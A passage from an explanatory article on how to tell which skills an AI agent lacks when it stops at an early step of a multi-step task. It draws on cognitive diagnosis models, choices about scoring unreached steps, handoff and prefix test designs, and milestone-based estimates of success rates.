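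Lin and Xu mention a weaker standard, generic identifiability, which allows the parameters to be undetermined for a negligible set of values, and note that it is often enough for analysing real data. Guess rates of exactly zero form such a negligible set, but zero is a realistic guess rate for a software installation. An agent that can't resolve a version conflict may meet the same error every time, with no lucky command to get past it. If agents without the skill got through 5% of the time, the chance of all 100 runs stopping at setup would be only 0.6%.

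School tests can fail the requirement too. Ma and de la Torre applied their model to 823 pupils' answers to part of TIMSS 2007, an international mathematics test. The map covers eight skills, and Lin and Xu point out that no question has a first step that requires just one of them. One two-part question is similar to the repository example. Its second part requires only the skill of comparing and using information from data, but pupils must first pass a part that requires three other skills. If guessing is impossible, a pupil who has only the data skill gets the same results as one who has no skills.

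Lin and Xu still see a use for such data. An analyst can group the profiles that the test can't separate and estimate their combined proportion. For the repository task, the analyst would report "no setup skill, statistics unknown" as a single category.

### A known population and an uncertain agent

Even when the model's parameters are identifiable, the team may not be able to diagnose a particular agent with confidence. Suppose the team has tested thousands of agents on a well-designed set of tasks and knows that the proportions are 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. A new agent then attempts only the repository task and stops at setup. Even if the team knows the proportions exactly, the chance that this agent lacks statistics is still 74%, so concluding that every such agent lacks the skill would be wrong for 26 of every 100.

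Testing this agent directly changes the estimate much more. If the agent fails a task that requires only statistics, the chance that it lacks that skill rises from 74% to 96%. If it passes, the chance falls to 14%, and a second pass on another such task lowers it to about 1%. The team needs to know the tasks' slip and guess rates to calculate these figures. After two passes, though, the correlation between skills in other agents hardly matters, since starting from the assumption that skills are independent would also give a chance below 1%.

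### An order of steps and a hierarchy of skills

The repository task itself requires installation before statistics, so the sequential model does not show whether an agent can have one skill without the other. A skill hierarchy, by contrast, is a claim about the agents. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (Gu and Xu, 2019) defines one skill as a prerequisite for another if nobody can have the second without the first. Under that definition, setup would be a prerequisite for statistics only if no agent had the profile "statistics only".

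Some sets of skills may really form a hierarchy. Gu and Xu cite Templin and Hoffman's analysis of the English grammar test to which Shang and colleagues applied their partial-mastery model. Templin and Hoffman found evidence that people first master rules about individual words, then rules for linking parts of a text, and then rules for forming words and combining them into phrases. That order leaves four possible profiles instead of eight. The evidence is fairly good because, for each kind of rule, some questions require only that kind. The questions are also separate, so everyone can attempt all of them, and the order can't simply result from people getting stuck on an early question.

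A test needs fewer tasks when some skills are prerequisites for others. Gu and Xu prove that if one skill is a prerequisite for all the others, two pass-or-fail tasks per skill are enough to determine the error rates and the proportions, provided that each task requires its skill and all of that skill's prerequisites. For the repository team, this would mean two setup-only tasks and two full tasks, with no need for a task that requires statistics alone. The minimum is even lower when the skills form a single chain, in which case six skills need eight tasks instead of twelve.

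Statistics-only tasks are hard to build, but skipping them means assuming that no agent knows only statistics, which is the profile the team wants to detect. In the population where the skills go together, removing the 10% of agents with that profile raises the probability that an agent that stops at setup lacks statistics from 74% to 91%. With repeated stops, the probability approaches 100% instead of 80%, even though the agent has never had the chance to use statistics.

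The cheaper set of tasks can't reveal the mistake either. If no agent has the profile "statistics only", a statistics-only task and a full task separate the remaining profiles in the same way, so the analyst may treat them as interchangeable. Only an agent with the excluded profile would show the difference, by passing the statistics-only task and failing the full one. Gu and Xu prove that a test is guaranteed to identify whatever hierarchy exists only if it includes a single-skill task for every skill. Without those tasks, the results might not contradict the team's assumed hierarchy even if it is wrong.

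### Scoring the steps an agent never attempted

An analyst tabulating step records has to decide what to enter for steps the agent never reached. Examiners face the same choice when pupils don't reach the last few items of a timed exam. Marking those items wrong penalises slow pupils for skills they had no time to show, while leaving them out removes any penalty for running out of time.

The standard software for diagnosis models records any steps after a failed one as missing. R Documentation's *Constructing a Dataset with Sequential Pseudo Items for Ordered Item Responses* describes a function that splits each multi-step item into a series of steps, each scored 0 or 1. If someone fails the first step, the function marks the second as missing rather than failed. In its example data, 3,825 people failed the first step of one item and another 14,241 failed the second, so the third is missing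 for all 18,066. An ordinary diagnosis program skips missing entries, so it can then fit the steps as if they were separate items.

For the repository task, this reproduces the sequential model exactly. A stop at setup contributes the chance of failing setup and nothing else. If the analyst enters a failure for statistics instead, the program also multiplies by the chance of failing the statistics step. With equally likely profiles, the diagnosis changes as follows:

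| Entry for the unattempted statistics step | Skills listed for that step | Chance that setup is missing | Chance that statistics is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Statistics | 90% | 50% |
| Failed | Statistics | 90% | 90% |
| Failed | Setup and statistics | 94.5% | 52% |

The error in the second row is serious because it makes an installation failure count as strong evidence that the agent is poor at statistics. Listing both skills for the step nearly removes that error but counts the failed installation twice, which makes the evaluator too confident that the agent lacks the setup skill.

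Entering the step as missing doesn't mean that the analyst can drop those runs and study the rest. The agents that reach the statistics step are a selected group. In the population where the skills go together, 77% of the runs that reach it come from agents with the statistics skill, although only 50% of all agents have it. The apparent success rate at the statistics step depends heavily on what the analyst does with the other runs:

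| Treatment of runs that stop at setup | Success rate at the statistics step |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 33% |
| Drop them | 70% |
| Give every agent a working installation | 47.5% |

A model fitted to both steps together can correct for the selection, since it includes the setup results and the correlation between the skills. But for agents that can't do the setup, its estimates of the statistics skill have to come from lucky passes, other tasks or assumptions.

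Treating an unreached step's result as missing also assumes that the agent's skill at that step didn't cause it to stop earlier. This assumption could be wrong if an agent reads the instructions, recognises a statistical analysis it can't do and gives up during the installation. The early stop would then be evidence about the agent's statistical skill. Evaluators can look for this in the run's record, for example by checking whether the agent was still trying to fix the installation when the run ended.

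### Retries and steps that change with the task

In the sequential model, a pupil who fails a step stops there, but an agent can usually try again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4's edits in the coding scaffold SWE-agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, and 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. An analyst should therefore score a step by whether the agent ever passes its checkpoint, rather than by whether its first attempt succeeds.

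This loses some information, because an agent that installs the software on the first attempt gets the same score as one that needs ten. *A Sequential Process Model for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment With Repeated Attempts* extends the sequential version of G-DINA to people who may answer a question more than once. One of the model's two forms uses latent transition analysis, which tracks changes in a person's skills. A similar approach might suit agents, which may learn from the error message of a failed attempt.

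The model also assumes that a step's slip and guess rates stay the same when the step becomes part of a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tested a similar assumption on chains of simple arithmetic in which every step can be checked. The first 24 steps of each 48-step chain were identical to those of a paired 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, attempted 100 such pairs, with eight runs at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter chains, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer ones.

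The same thing happened in three more comparisons on that model, using two new sets of 100 chains. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96. Zhao traced much of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt rather than to the request for more steps. These models did arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents. Still, the slip rate from a setup-only task may not apply to the setup step of a full task. If the rate in the full task were 30% instead of 10%, an agent that stopped at setup would have a 76% chance of lacking the skill, not 90%.

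### Sequential models of agent runs

No study seems to have fitted a full sequential diagnosis model, with a skill map and a row for each step, to AI agents' runs, though several have fitted parts of one.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) is the closest related work on sequential tasks. Its agents could end an episode at any of 20 steps by making a claim. The study models the chance that an agent makes a claim at each step, given that it has not already made one, based on the step, the experimental condition and the model family. This can show when agents stop and under which conditions they stop sooner, but it can't show which skills an agent lacks because the statistical model doesn't include skills.

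Work on time horizons, the lengths of tasks that agents can complete, has the same limitation. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Tasks it completes 80% of the time would then be 0.32 times as long as tasks it completes half the time. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish this decline, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve.

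Suppose half of all tasks have a 50% chance of failure at every step and the other half have 10%. The overall failure rate is 30% at the first step but 24% among tasks that reach the second, because more of the hard tasks have already failed, even though no task has become easier. Similarly, an analyst who pools step records from different agents could wrongly conclude that a later step is easy when only strong agents reach it.

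Liu and colleagues fitted the diagnostic model DINA to thousands of language models, but each question had one scored answer and no steps. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) summarises each run of a software agent and uses the summary to adjust the task's difficulty and discrimination in a four-parameter IRT model, but this model still gives each agent a single ability. Ge and colleagues suggest extending their work with the graded response and partial credit models, neither of which describes steps that an agent must pass in order.

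The step records for such a study would be easy to collect from any benchmark with verified checkpoints. Finding enough agents would be harder, since even a two-skill model needs examples of all four skill profiles to estimate their proportions. A team with only a few agents could fix the slip and guess rates in advance, as Luo and colleagues did with ordinary DINA, and diagnose each agent separately. The team would then also have to choose the starting probabilities, which would largely determine its conclusion about the statistics skill of an agent that never gets past setup.

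## Designing tasks that test later skills without the first hurdle

If an agent never gets past setup, the most direct way to find out whether it knows statistics is to give it a working installation and let it try. The evaluator passes the gate on the agent's behalf, so the skill behind the gate becomes the first one the agent needs. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea:

| Design | What the evaluator supplies | What the score then measures |
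|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The first part of a solution, already carried out | Finishing the task from a clean state |
| Oracle | One correct piece of information | How much the lack of it was holding the agent back |
| Given plan | The plan and the facts it relies on | Carrying out a plan |
| Handoff | The state in which another agent left the task | Continuing from that state |

### Starting from a partly finished solution

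*SUPER* (2024) is an early benchmark for running code from little-known research repositories, a task much like the repository example. Experts solved 45 tasks in notebooks, which are documents made up of separate cells of code. The designers then extracted 152 smaller problems from these solutions. For each one, they removed the cells that dealt with a single difficulty, such as a version conflict, and set a goal, such as getting the training script to finish. The evaluation software runs the other cells that the goal needs and shows them to the agent as if the agent had run them itself. The agent then has to resolve the difficulty to reach the goal.

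The best agent, which used GPT-4o, scored 46.1% on the smaller problems and 16.3% on whole tasks. That difference is unsurprising, since each task yielded three or four smaller problems on average, and an agent working on the whole task has to deal with all of them. The scores for each kind of problem are more informative:

| Kind of problem | Accuracy | Lines of code in the expert's solution |
|---|---|---|
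| Running the code without a graphics processor | 73% | 5.1 |
| Fixing other errors | 61% | 5.8 |
| Installing compatible libraries | 54% | 4.1 |
| Running the final experiment and reporting results | 43% | 6.5 |
| Configuring the experiment | 38% | 8.2 |
| Preparing the data | 27% | 22.7 |

The agent was worse at preparing data than at installing libraries. End-to-end runs that stopped at a version conflict would not have shown this. The data problems had by far the longest solutions, so the 27% may partly reflect the amount of work they required. GPT-4o is long out of date, so its scores don't describe current agents, but evaluators can use the same method on any agent.

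A prefix gives the agent information as well as installed software. The instructions in *SUPER* describe the remaining problem, for example that the code must run on an ordinary processor, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. The expert's cells also show how a competent person approached the project. An agent that passes can solve the problem once someone has identified it, but it might not have noticed the problem on its own.

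### Supplying one piece of information

An evaluator can also leave the whole task to the agent and supply a single fact. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, did this with software-repair tasks. From each task's reference solution and tests they extracted five kinds of information, added one kind at a time to the agent's instructions, and told the agent to trust it. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the success rate:

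| Information supplied | Bug fixes (23.2% without it) | New features (13.3%) | Restructuring code (28.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests that must still pass | +6.0 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| Where to edit | +13.9 | +8.3 | +10.6 |
| Which functions to use | +14.5 | +7.9 | +21.6 |
| The chain of function calls around the fault | +16.6 | +9.3 | +12.5 |
| Tests that the finished code must newly pass | +44.1 | +46.2 | +42.0 |

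Agents given all five pieces of information solved at least 97% of the tasks in every combination of model and benchmark that Li and colleagues tried. The agents could evidently write the code once they had the information. Li and colleagues didn't include a placebo message like Shao and colleagues', but the list of existing tests was a rough substitute. It added text and helped little, so extra text alone can't explain the large gains.

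The new tests also reveal exactly what the task demands, which the instructions often leave vague, so the gain from seeing them may not mean that agents are bad at working out how to test a fix. When Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of the requirements, the gain shrank by only 4%, which suggests that vague instructions may cause much of the original failure. The agent's skill matters too, because a stronger model could write useful tests without seeing the real ones. Its tests raised a weaker model's success by 19 to 28 points, while information the weaker model had gathered itself added at most 4 points.

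Oracle designs can miss gaps when an agent lacks two things at once. If it knows neither where to edit nor which functions to use, supplying only one may change nothing, and an evaluator who tries them separately could conclude that neither was missing. There may also be gates the evaluator didn't expect. When Li and colleagues asked agents to gather the information themselves, 11.5% of the attempts to write new tests failed because the agent didn't know how to run the repository.

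*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) goes further and supplies both the plan and the knowledge for a synthetic task, so that the task tests only execution. The repository team could do something similar by giving the agent the exact list of statistical commands to run. If the agent still failed, it would have trouble carrying out a plan, but success wouldn't show that it could choose the right analysis.

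### Comparing only the runs that arrive

All these designs take extra work, and an evaluator might hope to avoid it by looking only at runs in which the agent got past the gate by itself. That can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose a team tests two invented agents on 50 easy repositories and 50 hard ones, where the hard ones are hard both to install and to analyse:

| | Agent G | Agent H |
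|---|---|---|
| Easy repositories: installed | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Easy repositories: correct analysis after installing | 36 of 40 (90%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Hard repositories: installed | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hard repositories: correct analysis after installing | 3 of 10 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All repositories: correct analysis after installing | 39 of 50 (78%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

H is better at statistics on both kinds of repository, but G has the higher success rate among runs that reached the analysis. This is because G's poor installation skills stopped it from reaching most of the hard analyses, while H had to attempt them all. If the team gave both agents a working installation of all 100 repositories, G would get about 60 analyses right and H about 67.

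Comparing the agents only on repositories that both installed would remove this error. But most of those repositories would be easy ones, and the agents may still start the next step with different histories and different amounts of budget left.

### Handing a run from one agent to another

Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, avoid the problem by letting one agent do the first part of a task and different agents continue from identical copies of the result. They compared two saved versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. One had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. (Researchers usually call saved versions "checkpoints", but here that word keeps its earlier meaning of an event in a run.)

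The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating food or putting a pencil on a shelf. The experiment had four stages:

1. One version, the "reacher", acts for up to 48 actions.
2. After each action, the software checks whether the task is now exactly two actions from success. It does this by trying every possible action, and every action after that.
3. If the reacher gets that far, the software resets the task and replays the recorded actions to recreate the state. It does this once for each "solver" and confirms that both copies match the original.
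4. Each solver sees the same history and gets two actions to finish.

Each version acted as reacher and as solver, which gives four combinations. If the reacher never arrives, the run counts as a failure for both solvers, so success is again the arrival rate multiplied by the completion rate. These are the results for 30 tasks in rooms that did not appear in training, with four runs of each task per reacher:

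| Reacher | Solver | Arrival | Completion after arrival | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 13.3% | 43.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement | 13.3% | 93.8% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement | Imitation | 82.5% | 58.6% | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 82.5% | 96.0% | 79.2% |

Reinforcement learning improved both abilities. Over all 115 states that either version reached, the imitation solver completed the task from 56.5% and the reinforcement solver from 95.7%. The reinforcement solver succeeded in every state where the imitation solver did, and in 45 others. In one of those 45, the agent was already holding the pencil and only had to walk to a shelf and put it down. The imitation solver reasoned that it should go straight to a shelf, but used its first action to look around the room.

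The shares of the improvement due to reaching and to solving depend on which component is replaced first. Success rises by about 73 points from the first row to the last. Replacing the reacher first adds 42 points, and replacing the solver then adds 31. In the opposite order, the solver adds 7 points and the reacher 67. A better solver has little effect while the reacher rarely gets to the point where the solver takes over, just as better statistics skills hardly help an agent that can't install the software.

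The data also contain a real case of the bias among runs that arrive. Switching to the better solver helped 24.2 points more when the better reacher went first if we count all runs, but 12.6 points less if we count only runs that arrived. The difference among runs that arrived is very uncertain (the 95% interval is −45.8 to 22.7), because the imitation version arrived in only 16 runs, on six of the 30 tasks, while the reinforcement version arrived on 28 tasks.

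More time would not have helped the imitation version. In 102 of the 104 runs where it never arrived, it was repeating actions that changed nothing. On a second set of tasks, in familiar rooms, the reinforcement version arrived within eight actions in 47.5% of runs, while the imitation version arrived within 48 actions in 15.8%.

"Reaching" covers almost the whole task in this experiment, so a low arrival rate doesn't show which early skill was missing. The repository team would instead put the handoff right after the installation. Which of the two abilities matters more may also depend on the model. Liu and Qian ran a similar test on travel planning, with the handoff just before the model's last reply. In the smallest model, replacing only the solver raised success more than replacing only the reacher (14.4% against 7.8%), but in the largest, replacing only the reacher raised it more (38.9%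 against 29.4%).

### A gate that opened on its own

Handoffs show how an agent performs after someone else gets it past the first hurdle. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed a model learning to get past one by itself. They tested versions of a language model saved at successive stages of its initial training, before it was trained to act as an assistant. Each version attempted each of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified eight times.

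The first hurdle was the format of the agent's commands, since the scaffold can't carry out a command it can't parse. After the first training stage, 79.8% of the model's tool calls were valid. The second stage added question-answer pairs and examples of following instructions, and after it 97.1% were valid. At that point, however, the model solved only 10.2% of the tasks, and 36.3% of its runs produced a code change that could be applied.

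The rest of the improvement came in the third stage, which added records of agents at work. The share of runs with a usable change rose to 63.9%, and the model solved 27.3% of the tasks. It also edited and tested code more often and was less likely to get stuck repeating a command. An analyst who blamed the earlier failures on invalid commands would have expected this improvement one stage earlier.

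This result has two limitations. The third stage also taught the model to handle longer texts, so the records may not explain all of the improvement. Every run also began with three steps from another model's attempt, because an untrained model often doesn't know how to start. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps did not reveal the solution, but the steps could still point to relevant files. The scores therefore measure how well the model continues a task, and it might do worse if it had to start one.

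### Estimating success from separate stages

If evaluators can start an agent at any stage, they can measure its success rate at each stage separately and multiply the rates. Phuong and colleagues proposed this "milestone method" in 2024 for dangerous tasks that agents almost never complete.

Suppose a task has four stages, each with a 31.6% chance of success, so an agent completes 1% of its runs. A hundred full runs would produce one success on average, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, as large as the success rate. A hundred runs of each stage would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points.

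For tasks where an agent can't get through even a single stage, Phuong and colleagues proposed the "expert best-of-N" method. At each step the model writes several possible continuations, sorted from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Choosing continuation number i multiplies the estimated chance of success by

1 / (i × (i + 1))

The first continuation therefore counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12.

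Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for a direct comparison. Both methods gave estimates below the true success rate on every task. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| Task | Actual success | Milestone estimate | Best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
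| Following a trail of puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Writing and reusing a number-sequence script | 76% | 67% | 13.8% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone method underestimated success rates because many agents reached the right final answer without getting every intermediate value right and in order. When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that got every value right and in order, the true rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task, compared with seven under ordinary grading. An evaluator who multiplies stage results for the repository task would also underestimate success if some agents could skip the installation, for example by rewriting the analysis without the troublesome library.

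The best-of-N method has a worse problem, because it halves the estimate even for a step that nearly every continuation gets right. The doubling task has eight trivial steps, and (1/2)⁸ is 0.4%, the estimate in the table. Adding more trivial steps would lower the estimate further without making the task harder. The resulting probability therefore means little, but the method may still be useful for diagnosis, since an expert can steer an agent past a gate and then watch what it does alone.

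Starting each stage separately can also hide how an agent's approach in one stage affects the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has a 10% chance of finding a good approach at the start of each campaign, and that approach then gets it through both of two stages. Tested separately from fresh starts, the agent passes each stage 10% of the time, so multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but in a real campaign it succeeds 10% of the time. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each stage from the agent's own successful runs, but a prepared solution can't carry over the agent's approach.

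*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* is mainly about how much reassurance evaluators can take from an agent that fails every test. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. If its chance of success p is the same at all four, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 2.5% when p is 8.8%. The evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that p is below 8.8%, and that the agent's chance of passing all four milestones in one unbroken run is at most 0.088⁴, or 0.006%.

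The practical meaning of this result depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the same limit applies to only 10 attempts. The repository example is closer to the second case, because installed software usually stays installed.

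Even these limits assume that an agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests can't check this assumption.

### Skills that work alone but not in sequence

A prepared start can also overstate how well an agent would do on the full task, which is the main objection to all such designs. An agent may do well from a clean state and badly from the state its own earlier work leaves. For example, the repository agent might install a library version that loads correctly but handles missing values differently than the analysis expects. It would pass the installation step, pass a statistics test on the team's installation, and still get the full task wrong.

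*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind in simulated household robots. An agent called separately trained skills in turn, such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door. The researchers first tested each skill from a snapshot of a human demonstration, then ran whole tasks in which each skill started wherever the previous one had ended.

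| Skill, tested from a clean snapshot | Successes |
|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |

On whole tasks, the robot completed an average of only 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan. That seems too low to be explained only by the need for many steps to all succeed. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 separate tests, or 87%. At that rate, a robot with a twelve-step plan, about the average length here, would complete an average of 44% of the steps before its first failure. The real robot completed less than half as much, even though it was allowed to retry.

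The comparison is rough because the skill tests are small and the two halves of the study use different standards. A vision model with human review judged the separate skills, while one person scored the whole tasks against a single plan and gave no credit for other valid routes. Rui and colleagues also had no way to restore a clean state in the middle of a live task, which would have been the most direct test of whether messy states caused the failures.

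They did try changing one handoff. At first the agent accepted a "move to" step once the robot had reached the right area. When they required the object to be within arm's reach, the robot made more attempts to get closer, and it completed one of ten tasks instead of none. One task is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a step can meet its own standard for completion and still leave the next step impossible.

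Robots that learned from tidy demonstrations may be unusually sensitive to untidy states. In the ALFWorld results, this sensitivity seems to depend on the agent. The imitation solver completed 43.8% of the states that its own version had reached and 58.6% of those the other version had reached. For the reinforcement solver, the figures were 93.8% and 96.0%. The first group had only 16 states, so this is only a hint, but an agent that had practised on its own mistakes would plausibly cope better with them.

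### A test design for the repository task

The repository team can use both kinds of start, a clean one to find out which skills the agent has and a natural one to see whether it can combine them. Suppose the team picks four repositories and makes three versions of each:

| Version | What the team supplies | What the agent must do | Setup | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup-only | The repository and a finished analysis script | Get the script to run and give the right result | 1 | 0 |
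| Statistics-only | A working installation with the data loaded | Choose and carry out the analysis | 0 | 1 |
| Combined | The repository | Both | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are the skill map. The statistics-only version also meets Lin and Xu's condition that some task begin with a step requiring only the skill being tested. All versions use the same repositories, so a difference between versions can't come from one set of repositories being harder. The agent must not keep notes between runs, or it could carry a solution from one version to another.

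Before relying on the results, the team should check that each task tests only the skills it is meant to test. In the statistics-only version, a reference analysis must run on the installation as supplied, since one missing package would make the task test setup as well. The instructions should state the research question without naming the method, because choosing the method is part of the skill. The setup-only version needs a script that uses everything the analysis will use, so that an incomplete installation doesn't pass.

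With the slip rate of 0.1 and guess rate of 0.05 used earlier, and an even chance at the start, four single-skill tasks are enough for a fairly clear answer:

| Passed out of 4 | Chance that the agent has the skill |
|---|---|
| 4 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 0 | About 0.01% |

Three or four passes can count as having the skill, and none or one as lacking it. Two passes call for more tasks, and if the results stay mixed, "setup" or "statistics" may be too broad a label. The figures assume that the four results are independent and none of the tasks is faulty. The combined tasks then help to interpret the profile:

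| Setup-only | Statistics-only | Combined | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The agent has both skills and can combine them |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | Only setup is missing, and it was hiding the statistical skill |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | Statistics is missing |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Both are missing, or a shared cause such as the scaffold blocks everything |
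| Passes | Passes | Fails | The agent has both skills but something goes wrong between them |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The combined tasks have a way around the installation, so the map is wrong |

The results for the agent that got stuck on a version conflict would probably match the second or fourth row. If they match the fourth, the team should repeat the tests in a different scaffold before concluding that the agent lacks both skills.

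The fifth row is the pattern that the robot study warns about. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. An agent that slips on 10% of stages would complete 81% of the combined tasks, and its chance of failing all four would be about 0.1%. To find the cause, the team can start the statistics stage in four ways, changing one thing at a time:

| Installation | History the agent sees | Budget | If the agent first fails here, the likely cause is |
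|---|---|---|---|
| The team's | None | Full | Statistics itself |
| The agent's own | None | Full | Something in the installation it left behind |
| The agent's own | Its own installation work | Full | Distraction or confusion from the long history |
| The agent's own | Its own installation work | Whatever was left | Too little time or too few tokens |

This requires exact copies of the agent's finished installations, like those Liu and Qian made of household states. If the agent never completes an installation, the team can copy ones that other agents have completed. These are likely to be less tidy than one prepared by an engineer, so they give a better idea of how the agent would do if a colleague, human or AI, handled the setup.
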